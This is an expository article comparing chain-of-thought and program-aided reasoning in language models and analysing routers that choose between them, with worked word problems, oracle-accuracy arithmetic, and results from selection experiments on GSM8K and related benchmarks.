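# Choosing between program-aided and chain-of-thought answers, question by question

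## What does a router choose between?

A large language model is a computer system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer a question that takes several steps in two ways. In chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary prose and states an answer at the end. In program-aided reasoning, it writes a short program, and a separate piece of software called an interpreter runs the program to produce the answer. The two methods fail on partly different questions, so many systems contain a router, which is any rule or model that decides for each question which method's answer the user gets.

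The prose method came first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples into the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. With eight examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Models can now also write step-by-step prose without examples, either because the prompt tells them to or because their training rewarded it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*). Late in 2022, two groups posted nearly the same program-aided method within a short time of each other. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) called theirs a program-aided language model, in *PAL*, and Chen, Ma and colleagues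 (2022) called theirs PoT, short for the title of their paper, *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. A 2025 survey, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, still treats these two as the representative program-aided methods.

### Two questions, each solved both ways

A shop receives 17 crates of 288 bottles each and finds 349 bottles broken. How many are whole? In prose, the solution runs: 17 times 288 is 4,896, and 4,896 less 349 is 4,547. The plan is easy and the weak point is the product. Without a calculator, the model produces the digits of 4,896 in the same way as it produces words, and if it writes 4,876 instead, the next step carries the slip through to 4,527. A program leaves the product to the interpreter:

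```python
crates = 17
bottles_per_crate = 288
broken = 349
answer = crates * bottles_per_crate - broken
```

Provided that the model has copied the numbers and chosen the right operations, this returns 4,547 every time.

*Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2023) includes an arithmetic error from ChatGPT's chain-of-thought answer to a question about the cost of repaving two streets. ChatGPT calculates 194 × 490 as 94,860 instead of 95,060, so its final answer is $200 too low. Its program for the same question returns the right figure. The leading models of 2026 rarely get a product of this size wrong, but the chance of an error grows with the length of the calculation. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with fifty additions in a row. If each is right with probability 0.9, all fifty are right with probability 0.9^50, or about half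 of one percent.

The second question turns the advantage around. Mia gives away a third of her marbles and then 4 more, and has 10 left. How many did she have at the start? Prose can work backwards from the end of the story. Before she gave away the 4 she had 14; those 14 were two thirds of what she began with; a third is therefore 7, and she began with 21. A plain program is a list of assignments that the interpreter executes from top to bottom, and every variable needs a value before a later line can use it. Here the story opens with the one number that nobody knows. The model has to turn the story around before it can write the first line, and it may turn it around badly:

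```python
marbles_left = 10
given_later = 4
before_that = marbles_left + given_later
answer = before_that + before_that / 3
```

The last line adds a third of 14, but Mia gave away a third of her original marbles. The program runs without an error message and returns 18.67.

Zhao and colleagues also found a real case like this. In the problem, Seth is twice as old as Brooke, and in two years their ages will add up to 28. In its chain-of-thought answer, ChatGPT called Brooke's age x, solved 3x + 4 = 28 and correctly gave Seth's current age as 16. In its program, it treated "twice as old" as a fixed difference of four years and got 14.

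Programs can handle unknowns. Chen and colleagues let their programs use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, so the model can declare the number of marbles as a symbol m, write m − m/3 − 4 = 10, and pass the equation to a solver. *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (Jie, Luong and colleagues, 2023) shows programs in two languages solving a question about three unknown ages this way. Unknowns are a problem for programs that must give every variable a value, as those in PAL's arithmetic examples do.

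The methods differ in more than arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues read 100 discordant GSM8K questions, meaning questions that exactly one method got right, with 50 in each direction. Some prose failures were bookkeeping errors. In a question about cleaning supplies, the prose answer multiplied by the price of a pack of cloths twice, which turned a small profit into a loss of $140. Some program failures were misreadings. In a question where two pairs of heels together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots, the program subtracted the five dollars from the price of the heels instead of adding them. Because the sample contains 50 cases of each kind by design, it shows what sorts of error each method makes but not how often either fails.

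### From a prompt to an executed answer

A PAL prompt begins with a few solved examples. In a chain-of-thought prompt, each example has a question, reasoning steps, and an answer. Gao and colleagues leave out the answer and write the steps as Python statements, each with or without an English comment above it, which the interpreter skips. The new question goes at the end of the prompt, and the model follows the examples by writing a program. The system runs that program once in a Python interpreter and returns the result, so the model never states an answer itself.

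Writing a solution in Python is of little use unless an interpreter runs it. Gao and colleagues tested this by restoring the final answers to the examples, so that Codex, the OpenAI model they used, wrote the program and then had to work out its result itself. Codex solved 23.2% of GSM8K this way, compared with 72.0% when the interpreter ran the code. The wording of the program also affects the model's accuracy, even though a program gives the same result whether a variable is called `marbles_left` or `q7`. When Gao and colleagues removed the comments and replaced the variable names with random characters, accuracy on two sets of questions (one about coloured objects, one about dates) fell below that of plain prose.

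PoT works similarly, and Chen and colleagues also tested it with only an instruction and no examples. In that setting, they had to discourage the model from using the comment sign, because it tended to reason in the comments instead of in the code. For one set of multiple-choice questions, a program was not enough, so they fed its result back to the model, which worked out the final answer in prose. In their example, the program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the first train left at 11 a.m. and the answer options are times of day.

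Tool-integrated reasoning (TIR) routinely returns the program's output to the model. In *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model first writes prose reasoning, r₁, and then a program, a₁. An interpreter runs the program, and its output, o₁, is added to the text. The model then writes more prose, r₂, which may correct the program, take up another part of the problem, or conclude. The whole record has the form r₁a₁o₁ … rₙ. The loop stops when the model puts an answer in a box or reaches the limit on rounds, which is three in these experiments. For Mia's marbles, the model could reason in r₁ that the 4 must come back first, and leave only the arithmetic to the program.

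In the last step, PAL returns the interpreter's output as the answer, while in TIR the model reads that output and then writes the answer in rₙ. The procedure does not ensure that this answer matches the output. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) calls the difference between what a solver establishes and what the user is then told the "narration gap".

### Faithful, and correct

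This difference matters for faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that led the model to its output. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. A chain of thought may be faithful or not, and its wording does not determine which. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) reprints a case in which a prose solution adds up sums of money, gets $200, and then gives the answer 0, which appears nowhere in the steps. The paper's remedy is to have the model write the steps in a language that a deterministic solver can execute, and to use the solver's output as the answer. Such a system is faithful by construction because its design ensures that the answer comes only from the stated steps.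 However, this guarantee applies only once the program is written. The model may already have worked out the answer in its preceding reasoning, a behavior that *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) sets out to define.

Neither property implies a correct answer. The faulty marble program is a faithful account of how the system got to 18.67, which is wrong. A correct answer can also come with an unfaithful explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, where it should be 13, and a few lines later uses 13 to add up the perimeter without mentioning a correction. The perimeter is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would not have got it. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that tests of faithfulness must not use correct answers as their standard, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes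 as well as its successes.

### Five ways to choose

Routers differ mainly in what information they have when they choose, and this also settles how many solutions somebody has to pay for.

The most direct approach is post-solution selection, which solves the question both ways and compares the results. In Zhao and colleagues' version, if the chain-of-thought solution and the program give the same answer, that answer is used. If they differ, a language model receives the question and both solutions as a multiple-choice item and picks one. In most of their experiments, the model is given the chain-of-thought solution's answer but not the program's output, only its code. This method requires two solutions for every question, plus an extra model call whenever they disagree.

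Pre-solution routing avoids the work of solving a question both ways, because the router chooses a method from the question alone. The choice itself usually takes little computation. *Once Upon an Input* (2025) has the model assess the question, and its own chances of success with each method, against ten criteria before it chooses prose or a program. Such a router would have to recognise from the wording alone that Mia's question contains a hidden unknown.

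With switching, the system tries one method, checks the result, and moves to another method if the check fails. The router bases its decision on one finished solution and the result of its check. An easy question needs one solution and one check, while a hard one may need two or more of each. The simplest check is whether the program ran at all, and switching only when it didn't is called fallback. Chain of Code, a similar method from 2023, runs generated code in an interpreter where it can and otherwise has the language model emulate the execution. Fallback would not help Mia, because the program that returns 18.67 runs without error.

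Voting compares only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. In self-consistency, which uses a single method, the system samples many solutions to the same question and returns the most frequent answer. Gao and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per question, as did Chen and colleagues. Agreement voting pools answers from different methods. One prose answer and one program answer can only agree or tie, so the system must generate at least three solutions for a vote to settle disagreements.

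The remaining option is to train the answering model to choose for itself, without a separate router. As it writes, the model switches to code or continues in prose based on the question and what it has written so far. It generates only one solution per question, but the training takes extra work. For ToRA, Gou and colleagues first had GPT-4 write about 16,000 example solutions.

### The questions used for testing

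Most comparisons of these routers use the same few test sets. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, much like the two above but usually with smaller numbers. According to a count that Gao and colleagues cite, half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. They built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. When they compared 25 prose solutions with and without the large numbers, the reasoning was nearly identical in 16, which suggests that arithmetic is the main cause of failure on GSM-Hard. SVAMP consists of 1,000 short arithmetic problems, made by varying existing ones to catch models that rely on surface patterns. MATH contains much harder problems from mathematics competitions. *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024) counts 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing.

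FOLIO questions involve almost no arithmetic. Each item gives a set of premises and a conclusion in English, and the task is to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or left open by the premises. For logic questions like these, the "program" is a translation into a formal language. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model writes the translation, a deterministic solver derives the result, and a final component translates the result into English.

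## How much could a perfect choice gain?

A router returns one of the answers that the methods produce, so its choice matters only when one method is right and the other is wrong. It can improve on the better method only on questions that the weaker method alone gets right. Oracle accuracy is the score of an imaginary router that picks the correct answer whenever either method produces it, so it equals the share of questions that at least one method gets right. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a study of financial reasoning, computes oracle accuracy for several ways of answering and classes it as an upper bound that nobody can deploy, because choosing perfectly requires the answer key.

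### Why the methods miss different questions

Zhao and colleagues sorted the errors in their 100 discordant questions by cause. Programs did better at exact arithmetic, as in the repaving question, and at keeping track of how quantities depend on one another (which the paper calls logical decomposition), as in the question about cleaning supplies. Prose did better at understanding the wording and at flexibility, which here means reasoning backwards as well as forwards. The sorting took some judgement. The question about Seth's and Brooke's ages counts as a failure of flexibility, though the error was arguably just a misreading of "twice as old".

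Even with the same model, which method does better can depend on the questions. *Plan, Verify and Switch* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that switches between methods, first measured each method alone with gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model of the time. On GSM8K the two were close, at 80.2% for prose and 77.2% for programs. On GSM-Hard, which has larger numbers, both scores fell, but programs led by about 19 points, 61.8% to 42.4%. On Algebra, a set of 222 word problems that equations can solve, prose led by 19 points, 81.5% to 62.5%.

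Algebra problems contain many unknowns, which plain programs handle badly, as with Mia's marbles. One failed program used Alyssa's share of some chicken nuggets before assigning it a value, so Python stopped with an error. When the same model wrote linear equations for a solver to solve, it got 82.3% on Algebra. But it got only 63.8% on GSM8K with this method, so equations are not a general solution.

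Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, separated planning a solution from executing it. A model wrote the plan as a Python program or, for logic questions, as a formal specification. They then compared three ways of getting an answer from the plan. The model stated the answer directly, the model worked through the plan step by step in prose, or an external solver ran it. Across GSM8K, its large-number variant and two sets of logic questions, the solver did best with most models. A program's advantage therefore lies in execution. An interpreter follows the code exactly, so when a program runs but gives a wrong result, the cause is nearly always a faulty plan.

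Newer models have changed which problems favor programs. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and let it rewrite a program up to ten times if the interpreter reported a syntax error. On GSM8K, prose reached 94.6%, against 87.7% for Python programs that the model wrote without a worked example. On GSM-Hard, programs still beat prose, scoring 78.0% in their best setting against 69.1%.

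The widest gaps were outside arithmetic. A zebra puzzle gives clues about a row of houses, for instance that the pizza lover lives next door to the person who likes red, and asks who lives where. A solver can try arrangements, backing up whenever it reaches a contradiction, until one fits. Python programs solved 71.7% of 1,000 such puzzles and prose solved 28.2%. Part of that lead came from the worked example in the program prompt. Without it, the programs solved 38.1%. Prose did better on EntailmentBank, where the task is to derive a conclusion step by step from known facts. It scored 81.8%, against 27.4% for programs in the logic language Prolog. A Prolog program has to include even the rules that a reader would take for granted, and GPT-4o often left some out.

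He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a question states nearly everything needed to answer it but has many possibilities to search. It also helps a weak model. CodeLlama-13B, a small model specialised in code, answered 38.9% of GSM8K questions correctly with programs and 22.1% in prose, so the better method depends on the model as well as the question. The solver experiments used only these two models, and neither is a reasoning model, trained to work through a question at length before answering. A model that can backtrack in prose might need the solver less, so the puzzle result may not apply to it.

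### Counting the gain

Suppose that both methods get a share c of the questions right, that the better method alone gets a further share a, and the weaker method alone a share b. The better method then scores c + a. A router's selection success rate, s, is the fraction of discordant questions on which it picks the correct method, so the router scores c + s(a + b). The difference between the two scores is

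gain = s(a + b) − a.

A perfect router has s = 1 and gains b. A router that always picks the method that is better overall has s = a/(a + b) and gains nothing, so a useful router must have a higher s than that.

Both shares follow from figures that papers usually print. Subtracting the better method's accuracy from the oracle's gives b, and subtracting the weaker method's gives a. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues measured 94.6% for prose and 94.0% for programs, with the oracle 2.5 points above prose, so b is 2.5 and a is 3.1. Their selector, a language model that reads both solutions, picked correctly on 72.6% of the discordant questions, which make up 5.6% of the total. Its gain over prose is therefore 0.726 × 5.6 − 3.1, or 1.0 point, which matches the gain they report. With Codex, programs are the better method, at 71.5% against 64.4%, and the same calculation gives 0.748 × 27.1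 − 17.1, or 3.2 points, which also matches the reported gain.

| Model on GSM8K | Better method alone right (a) | Weaker method alone right (b) | Selection success rate (s) | Gain by the formula | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17.1 | 10.0 | 74.8% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT | 10.2 | 8.6 | 60.4% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 72.6% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For ChatGPT, the paper reports a gain of 1.8 points, but the formula gives 1.2. The difference is eight or nine questions out of 1,319, too many to be explained by rounding. In two other ChatGPT runs on GSM8K, one with the order of the two solutions swapped and one without written explanations, the reported gains are also about 0.7 points above the formula. Such a consistent gap looks like a difference in counting, but the cause can't be determined from the printed figures. The ChatGPT gains are best read as uncertain by more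 than half a point.

The Codex and GPT-4 selectors were about equally good at choosing. Codex gained three times as much because exactly one of its two methods was right on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4. A better model leaves fewer questions where the choice matters. The success rate a selector needs on those questions also depends on how much the two methods differ in accuracy. With Codex, a selector must choose correctly more than 63.1% of the time to improve accuracy, and one that did so 60% of the time would have lowered it by 0.8 points. With GPT-4, whose methods are closer in accuracy, the break-even rate is 55.4%.

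Two topics within MATH show that average accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a perfect choice would gain. In number theory, Liu and colleagues measured 32.2% for prose and 31.2% for programs, but at least one method was right on 50.5% of the questions. A perfect choice would gain 18.3 points over prose alone, and a router would gain something if it chose correctly on slightly more than half of the questions that only one method got right. In geometry, prose got 24.4%, programs 8.8% and a perfect choice 27.6%. Using prose for every geometry question is hard to beat, because the possible gain is only 3.2 points and a router has to choose correctly on more than 85% of such questions to avoid doing harm.

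Since the accuracy gap is a − b, b is half the difference between the discordant share and the gap. For Codex, that is (27.1 − 7.1)/2, or 10 points. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) derives a related limit for two models with average accuracy m and gap Δ: no selector can gain more than the smaller of m and 1 − m, minus Δ/2. At a fixed average, each additional point of gap lowers this limit by half a point. For Codex's two methods the limit is 28.5 points, far above the actual headroom of 10, because both methods were wrong on 18.5% of the questions.

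Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, prove a break-even rule for a pool of any size. A router beats the best single method exactly when its error rate on the questions where the choice matters is below the oracle's lead over that method divided by the share of such questions. With two methods, this is the break-even above, stated in terms of errors.

### Can a selector worse than chance help?

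The formula treats each method as simply right or wrong on a question. A language model that samples its answers may be right on one run and wrong on the next, and Zhao and colleagues prove a version that allows for this. Let m₁ be the method with the better overall accuracy and m₂ the other. For a question x, R(x) is m₂'s probability of a correct answer minus m₁'s. The router picks whichever method is more likely to be right on x with probability ρ(x). Their Proposition 1 gives the router's error rate as

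err = err₁ − E[ |R(x)| · (ρ(x) − 1{R(x) < 0}) ],

where err₁ is the error rate of m₁, E is an average over questions, and 1{R(x) < 0} equals 1 if m₁ is the likelier method on x and 0 otherwise. On a question that favours m₁, a correct pick only matches what m₁ would have done anyway, and a wrong pick costs |R(x)|. On a question that favours m₂, a correct pick earns |R(x)| and a wrong pick costs nothing. A router gains by leaving m₁ at the right moments.

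Theorem 1 of the same paper concerns ρ, the average of ρ(x) over all questions. It states that for any positive number, however small, there exist a set of questions, two methods and a router such that the router beats both methods even though ρ is below that number. The paper uses this to argue that selection need not be very accurate, which it takes as support for using an ordinary language model as the selector without training it for the job.

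The theorem holds, but it depends on giving every question the same weight. Suppose there are 100 questions. On the first, m₁ is almost always right and m₂ almost always wrong, a difference of 0.99 in accuracy. On each of the other 99, m₂ is more accurate by 0.01, so the two methods have the same overall accuracy. A router that picks the better method on the first question and only one of the others has an average selection accuracy of 2%, yet it still beats m₁ by one hundredth of a percentage point. Its 98 mistakes barely lower its accuracy because the two methods are almost equally accurate on those questions.

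Weighting each question by |R(x)|, the amount at stake, removes the paradox. Call the total at stake on questions that favour m₁ N, and the total on questions that favour m₂ P. Because m₁ is at least as accurate overall, N cannot be smaller than P, so N is at least half of the total N + P. By Proposition 1, the router gains only if the weighted sum of its correct picks exceeds N. Divide both sides by N + P, and the condition becomes

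weighted selection accuracy > N/(N + P) ≥ 1/2.

So a selector that does worse than chance on the questions where the choice matters cannot beat the better method. In the example, the weighted accuracy is 1.00/1.98, or 50.5%, just above chance.

If each method is always right or always wrong on a given question, |R(x)| is 1 on the discordant questions and 0 on all others, and the weighted accuracy equals the selection success rate s. Experiments report s, so Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect a gain when s is below one half. Zhao and colleagues' example of a weak selector that still helps is consistent with this. On questions about dates, ChatGPT picked correctly 53.6% of the time, and the break-even rate was only 52.0% because the methods were close in accuracy. A mediocre selector may be good enough when the methods are equally accurate and often disagree.

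### Why oracle accuracy promises too much

Oracle accuracy would rise even if the two methods were the same method run twice, with nothing to choose between them. Zhao and colleagues paired ChatGPT's chain-of-thought answers with a second set from the same prompt, made at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, and 0.1 adds very little. Both sets scored 80.8% on GSM8K, but the oracle for the pair scored 7.5 points higher. For chain-of-thought answers paired with program-aided ones, the headroom was 8.6 points.

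This happens because the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same question. The oracle improves on the first run whenever that run fails and the second succeeds. If the model succeeds with probability p on each of two independent runs, the chance of this is p(1 − p), which is largest, at one quarter, when p is one half. A headroom of 7.5 points would arise if the model had an even chance of success on 30% of the questions and the outcome was certain on the other 70%.

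The 1.1-point gap between 8.6 and 7.5 is not a reliable measure of the real difference between prose and programs, because the second pairing may not contain the same amount of noise as the first, and some of its headroom may reflect real differences between the methods. Liu and colleagues found clearer support for diversity on GSM8K, where three attempts with programs gave an oracle accuracy of 84.08%, while one attempt each with prose, programs and equations gave 92.72%. But they always took the model's most likely continuation, so the repeated attempts varied less than they would have with sampling. Both experiments show that prose and programs complement each other, but their results differ on how much of the headroom this explains.

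Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, splits the gap between a router and an oracle into two parts. Suppose option i answers a question correctly with probability pᵢ. A router that must choose before any answer is available can do no better than the largest pᵢ, even if all of these probabilities are known. An oracle that takes one answer from each option and keeps any correct one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, provided the answers are independent. With two options that are each right half the time, the router's limit is 0.5 and the oracle's success rate is 0.75. With ten options that are each right one time in ten, the figures are 0.1 and 0.65. The first part of the gap is how far the router falls short of the best choice it could make in advance. The second is the oracle's advantage over that best choice, which no router that chooses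 in advance can gain.

Some routers could capture that premium. A selector that takes both finished solutions as input can detect an error in one of them, even if both came from the same method, so the higher ceiling applies to it. A router that chooses before any solution is written is limited to the lower ceiling.

Chen measured the premium for eleven open models, with 30 answers from each model to each question. Chen's choice is between models, not methods, but the probabilities work the same way. The premium was 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are averages over all the questions, but only 13 of the 500 GSM8K questions that Chen used had any premium, at an average of 14 points each. On GPQA-Diamond, 73 of the 198 questions did.

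Both parts of the gain shrink with stronger models. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, ran two reasoning models and one older model on MATH-500, again with 30 answers per question. The reasoning models each scored 96.1%, and the older one scored 76.2%. Committing to the best model for each question would have gained an estimated 1.27 points over always using the smallest model, and keeping any correct answer from the three would have added another 0.59. Three runs of the smallest model produced at least one correct answer about as often as one run of each of the three. Choosing between models could therefore gain little on such questions, and the remaining gain seems to come more from chance variation between runs than from the models being good at different questions. The experiment did not include programs, so a solver might still help.

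Most published oracle figures rest on one answer per method, so they can also vary with which answer was drawn. In Chen's data, the oracle figure for the older model paired with the larger reasoning model ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending only on which of the 30 answers was kept. That range of nearly 3 points is much larger than the estimated gain from choosing perfectly between the two models in advance, which was 0.58 points.

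More samples help, but the estimate of the best commitment is still too high. When several methods are equally good on a question, taking the maximum picks the one that had the luckiest run. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) derives, under simplifying assumptions, that this bias grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it.

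Cakiroglu and colleagues tested how large an apparent advantage this can produce. They trained the same model five times, changing only the random seed, and had each version answer 240 geometry problems 16 times each. They counted a problem as covered by a version if at least 10% of its answers were right. Choosing the best version for each problem seemed to raise the share of problems covered by 11.3 percentage points over the best single version. They then randomly shuffled each problem's 80 results among the five versions to remove any real specialisation. The shuffled data still showed an average advantage of 9.6 points. When they used half of the answers to choose versions and the other half to score them, about 2 points remained.

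The test could miss small differences, so it does not prove that the versions were identical. Some specialisation is also real. In a control where the researchers planted a specialist that could be identified from a feature of the problem, a router recovered 7.9 of the oracle's 14.6 points. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found a milder bias in a related choice, how many samples to vote over for each science problem. Choosing and scoring on the same samples gave an apparent headroom of 14 to 17 points, 4 to 5 of which came from that reuse.

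Even a correctly estimated ceiling assumes that the router knows each method's chances on each question. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that an oracle gap shows only that the pool contains complementary correct answers, not whether a router could identify them from information available beforehand. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 ways of routing between models and found that many reached a similar accuracy, far below the oracle's, which suggests that this information is insufficient in practice.

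### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions inflate the oracle's accuracy further, because a method can be right by guessing. If two methods guess independently among k options, the chance that only the second is right is (1/k)(1 − 1/k), which is 19% with four options and 22% with three. On questions that ask for a number, like those in GSM8K, the chance is close to zero.

Drawing many answers per question makes the effect extreme. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) drew 32 answers per question from each of two small models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question. The share of questions with at least one correct answer was higher than the accuracy of a majority vote by 22.4 points for the Llama model and 10.8 points for the Qwen model. Someone picking options at random 32 times would include the correct one on 99.99% of questions.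 The models were not guessing at random, so chance does not explain the whole gap, but an oracle score counts lucky guesses the same as answers the models worked out.

A router that relies on signs of confidence cannot separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, since they look the same when the model makes them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses this fact to derive a limit for multiple-choice tests. At best, a signal computed from the model's own output could rank every answer the model knows above every wrong one. One such signal, agreement among a model's samples, stayed below the limit in all sixteen combinations of model and test in the study. The derivation assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses, which is a simplification because a model can often rule out some options.

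*OrchSLM* (2026), a study of routing among seven small models, fits this account. The gap between the oracle and the best router was small on mathematics and much larger on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests. These tests are also hard, so guessing may not be the only cause. As the study added models to the pool, the oracle's accuracy kept rising, while the router's usually peaked at three or four models.

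The same problem affects comparisons of prose with formal logic. On FOLIO, where the answer is true, false or undetermined, Liu and colleagues measured 58.8% for prose, 42.7% for translation into logic and 77.5% for the oracle. The oracle's 18.6-point lead over prose may overstate what a router could gain. If the second method had guessed at random among the three answers, it would have been right on a third of the 41.2% of questions that prose missed, and the oracle would still have led prose by 13.7 points.

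## Can a model that sees both solutions pick the right one?

Post-solution selection gives a router the most information, because it reads both finished solutions before choosing. Zhao and colleagues tested the simplest version, where the language model that wrote both solutions also picks between them. This method's gains on GSM8K depended partly on the layout of the prompt. With one of the models, swapping the order of the two solutions turned the gain into a loss.

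### The selection prompt

The model is prompted to choose only when the prose answer and the program's answer differ. It receives the question again with the two solutions labelled (A) and (B), and outputs the letter of the one it judges correct and, in most versions, a short explanation of what is wrong with the other. The system returns the chosen solution's answer, or picks one at random in the few cases where the model names neither.

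Worked examples at the start of the prompt show the model what kind of mistake to look for. Zhao and colleagues wrote them by hand, planting an error in one of two solutions to the same question. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The chain-of-thought solution correctly subtracts 15 from 23, but the program adds 5 and 3 instead of multiplying them. The example ends with the right choice and, for some models, the reason for it. For arithmetic questions, Codex and Llama 2 (Meta's family of open models) got eight such examples, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 got five.

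Without the program's output, the selector has to judge the program by reading its code. For Mia's marbles, it would see the faulty last line but not the result of 18.67, which can't be right because the number of marbles must be whole. Only the Llama 2 prompts include the output, and those runs differ from the others in too many ways to show how much it helps.

The model writes the letter of its choice before the explanation, so the explanation cannot affect that choice. Even so, ChatGPT picked correctly on 60.4% of the discordant questions with explanations and on 55.9% without them. If that difference is real, it must come from the explanations in the worked examples. For Codex and GPT-4, explanations changed the final accuracy by only 0.1 points, and Codex's best result came without them.

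### What selection added, and what it cost

Seven of the eight test sets, including GSM8K and SVAMP, contain arithmetic word problems, and the eighth contains questions about dates. On GSM8K, selection raised accuracy from 71.5% to 74.7% with Codex, from 80.8% to 82.6% with ChatGPT and from 94.6% to 95.6% with GPT-4. Selection was more accurate than the better single method in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and test set, equally accurate in three and slightly less accurate in two. On the date questions, it raised Codex's accuracy by 1.9 points, even though Codex's programs were 13 points more accurate than its chain-of-thought answers.

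Llama 2 also gained, though it was much weaker. On 600 GSM8K questions, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 35.3% for the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and from 15.0% to 16.2% for the 7-billion version. These gains are about twelve and seven questions, so they are weak evidence on their own.

Selection also works with self-consistency. Zhao and colleagues ran the procedure several times per question, with some randomness in the solutions, and took the most frequent final answer. The table gives ChatGPT's results on the 1,319 GSM8K questions, with costs at 2023 prices.

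| Method | Runs per question | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose only | 15 | 87.4% | $34 |
| Selection | 5 | 88.2% | $29 |
| Prose only | 40 | 88.3% | $90 |
| Selection | 15 | 89.2% | $88 |
| Prose only | 80 | 88.2% | $180 |
| Selection | 20 | 89.5% | $117 |

Five runs with selection did about as well as 40 prose samples at a third of the cost. That ratio overstates selection's advantage, because voting over prose had almost stopped improving by 15 samples. At equal cost, selection leads by just under one point, with 88.2% against 87.4% at around $30 and 89.2% against 88.3% at around $90.

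One pass over all the questions costs $2.25 for the prose solutions, $2.78 for the programs and $5.86 for the full procedure. The selection calls account for about $0.84 of the $5.86, so most of the extra cost comes from solving every question twice. The comparison doesn't include a plain vote over the same mixture of prose and program answers, so it can't separate the selector's contribution from the benefit of having two kinds of solution.

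### Different pairs and a stronger selector

Zhao and colleagues found that selection gained almost nothing when both solutions were prose. When ChatGPT chose between two prose solutions generated from the same prompt, accuracy did not improve, although perfect selection would have added 7.5 points. GPT-4 chose between ordinary prose and prose from a prompt with more complex examples. Selection scored 95.2%, compared with 95.1% for the better prompt alone. These results suggest that pairing prose with a program does not help only by giving the model a second look at its own work.

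The selectors were also less accurate on these pairs. ChatGPT picked correctly on 52.2% of the discordant questions, compared with 60.4% when choosing between a prose solution and a program. GPT-4 picked correctly on 58.8%, compared with 72.6%. Errors may be easier to spot when the two solutions take different forms. The GPT-4 figures come from about 51 and 74 questions, and chance could explain either model's difference on its own, but both differences are in the same direction.

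Improving the selector raised accuracy more than improving the pair of solutions. With chain-of-thought solutions from ChatGPT and programs from Codex, ChatGPT as selector reached 81.2%, 0.4 points above its own chain-of-thought score. GPT-4, choosing between the same solutions, picked correctly on 84.8% of the discordant questions and reached 84.4% overall. But GPT-4 answers 94.6% of GSM8K correctly by itself, so asking it directly would have been about ten points better. Using a stronger model as the selector therefore makes sense only where judging is much cheaper than solving.

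### Which solution comes first

Zhao and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with the two solutions in the opposite order. Codex scored 74.7% with the program first and 69.9% with the prose first, 1.6 points below its score with programs alone.

The paper gives both the selector's success rate and how often it chose prose on the discordant questions. Together, these show what it did in each direction. For Codex, prose alone was right on 10.0% of all questions and the program alone on 17.1%. With prose first, Codex chose prose on 71.9% of these discordant questions, or 19.5% of the total, and chose correctly on 56.7% of them, or 15.4% of the total. Let u be the share of all questions on which it chose prose and prose was right, and v the share on which it chose prose and the program was right. Then

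u + v = 19.5 and u + (17.1 − v) = 15.4,

so u is 8.9 and v is 10.6. Codex therefore picked the prose on 89% of the questions where only the prose was right (8.9 out of 10.0), but picked the program on only 38% of those where only the program was right. The table repeats the calculation for each model and order. ChatGPT's rows are approximate, because its printed figures do not quite fit together.

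| Selector | Listed first | Picks prose when only prose is right | Picks program when only program is right | Accuracy | Change from better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Prose | 89% | 38% | 69.9% | −1.6 |
| Codex | Program | 40% | 96% | 74.7% | +3.2 |
| ChatGPT | Prose | 96% | 18% | 82.6% | +1.8 |
| ChatGPT | Program | 82% | 23% | 81.6% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4 | Prose | 80% | 64% | 95.6% | +1.0 |
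| GPT-4 | Program | 65% | 61% | 95.1% | +0.5 |

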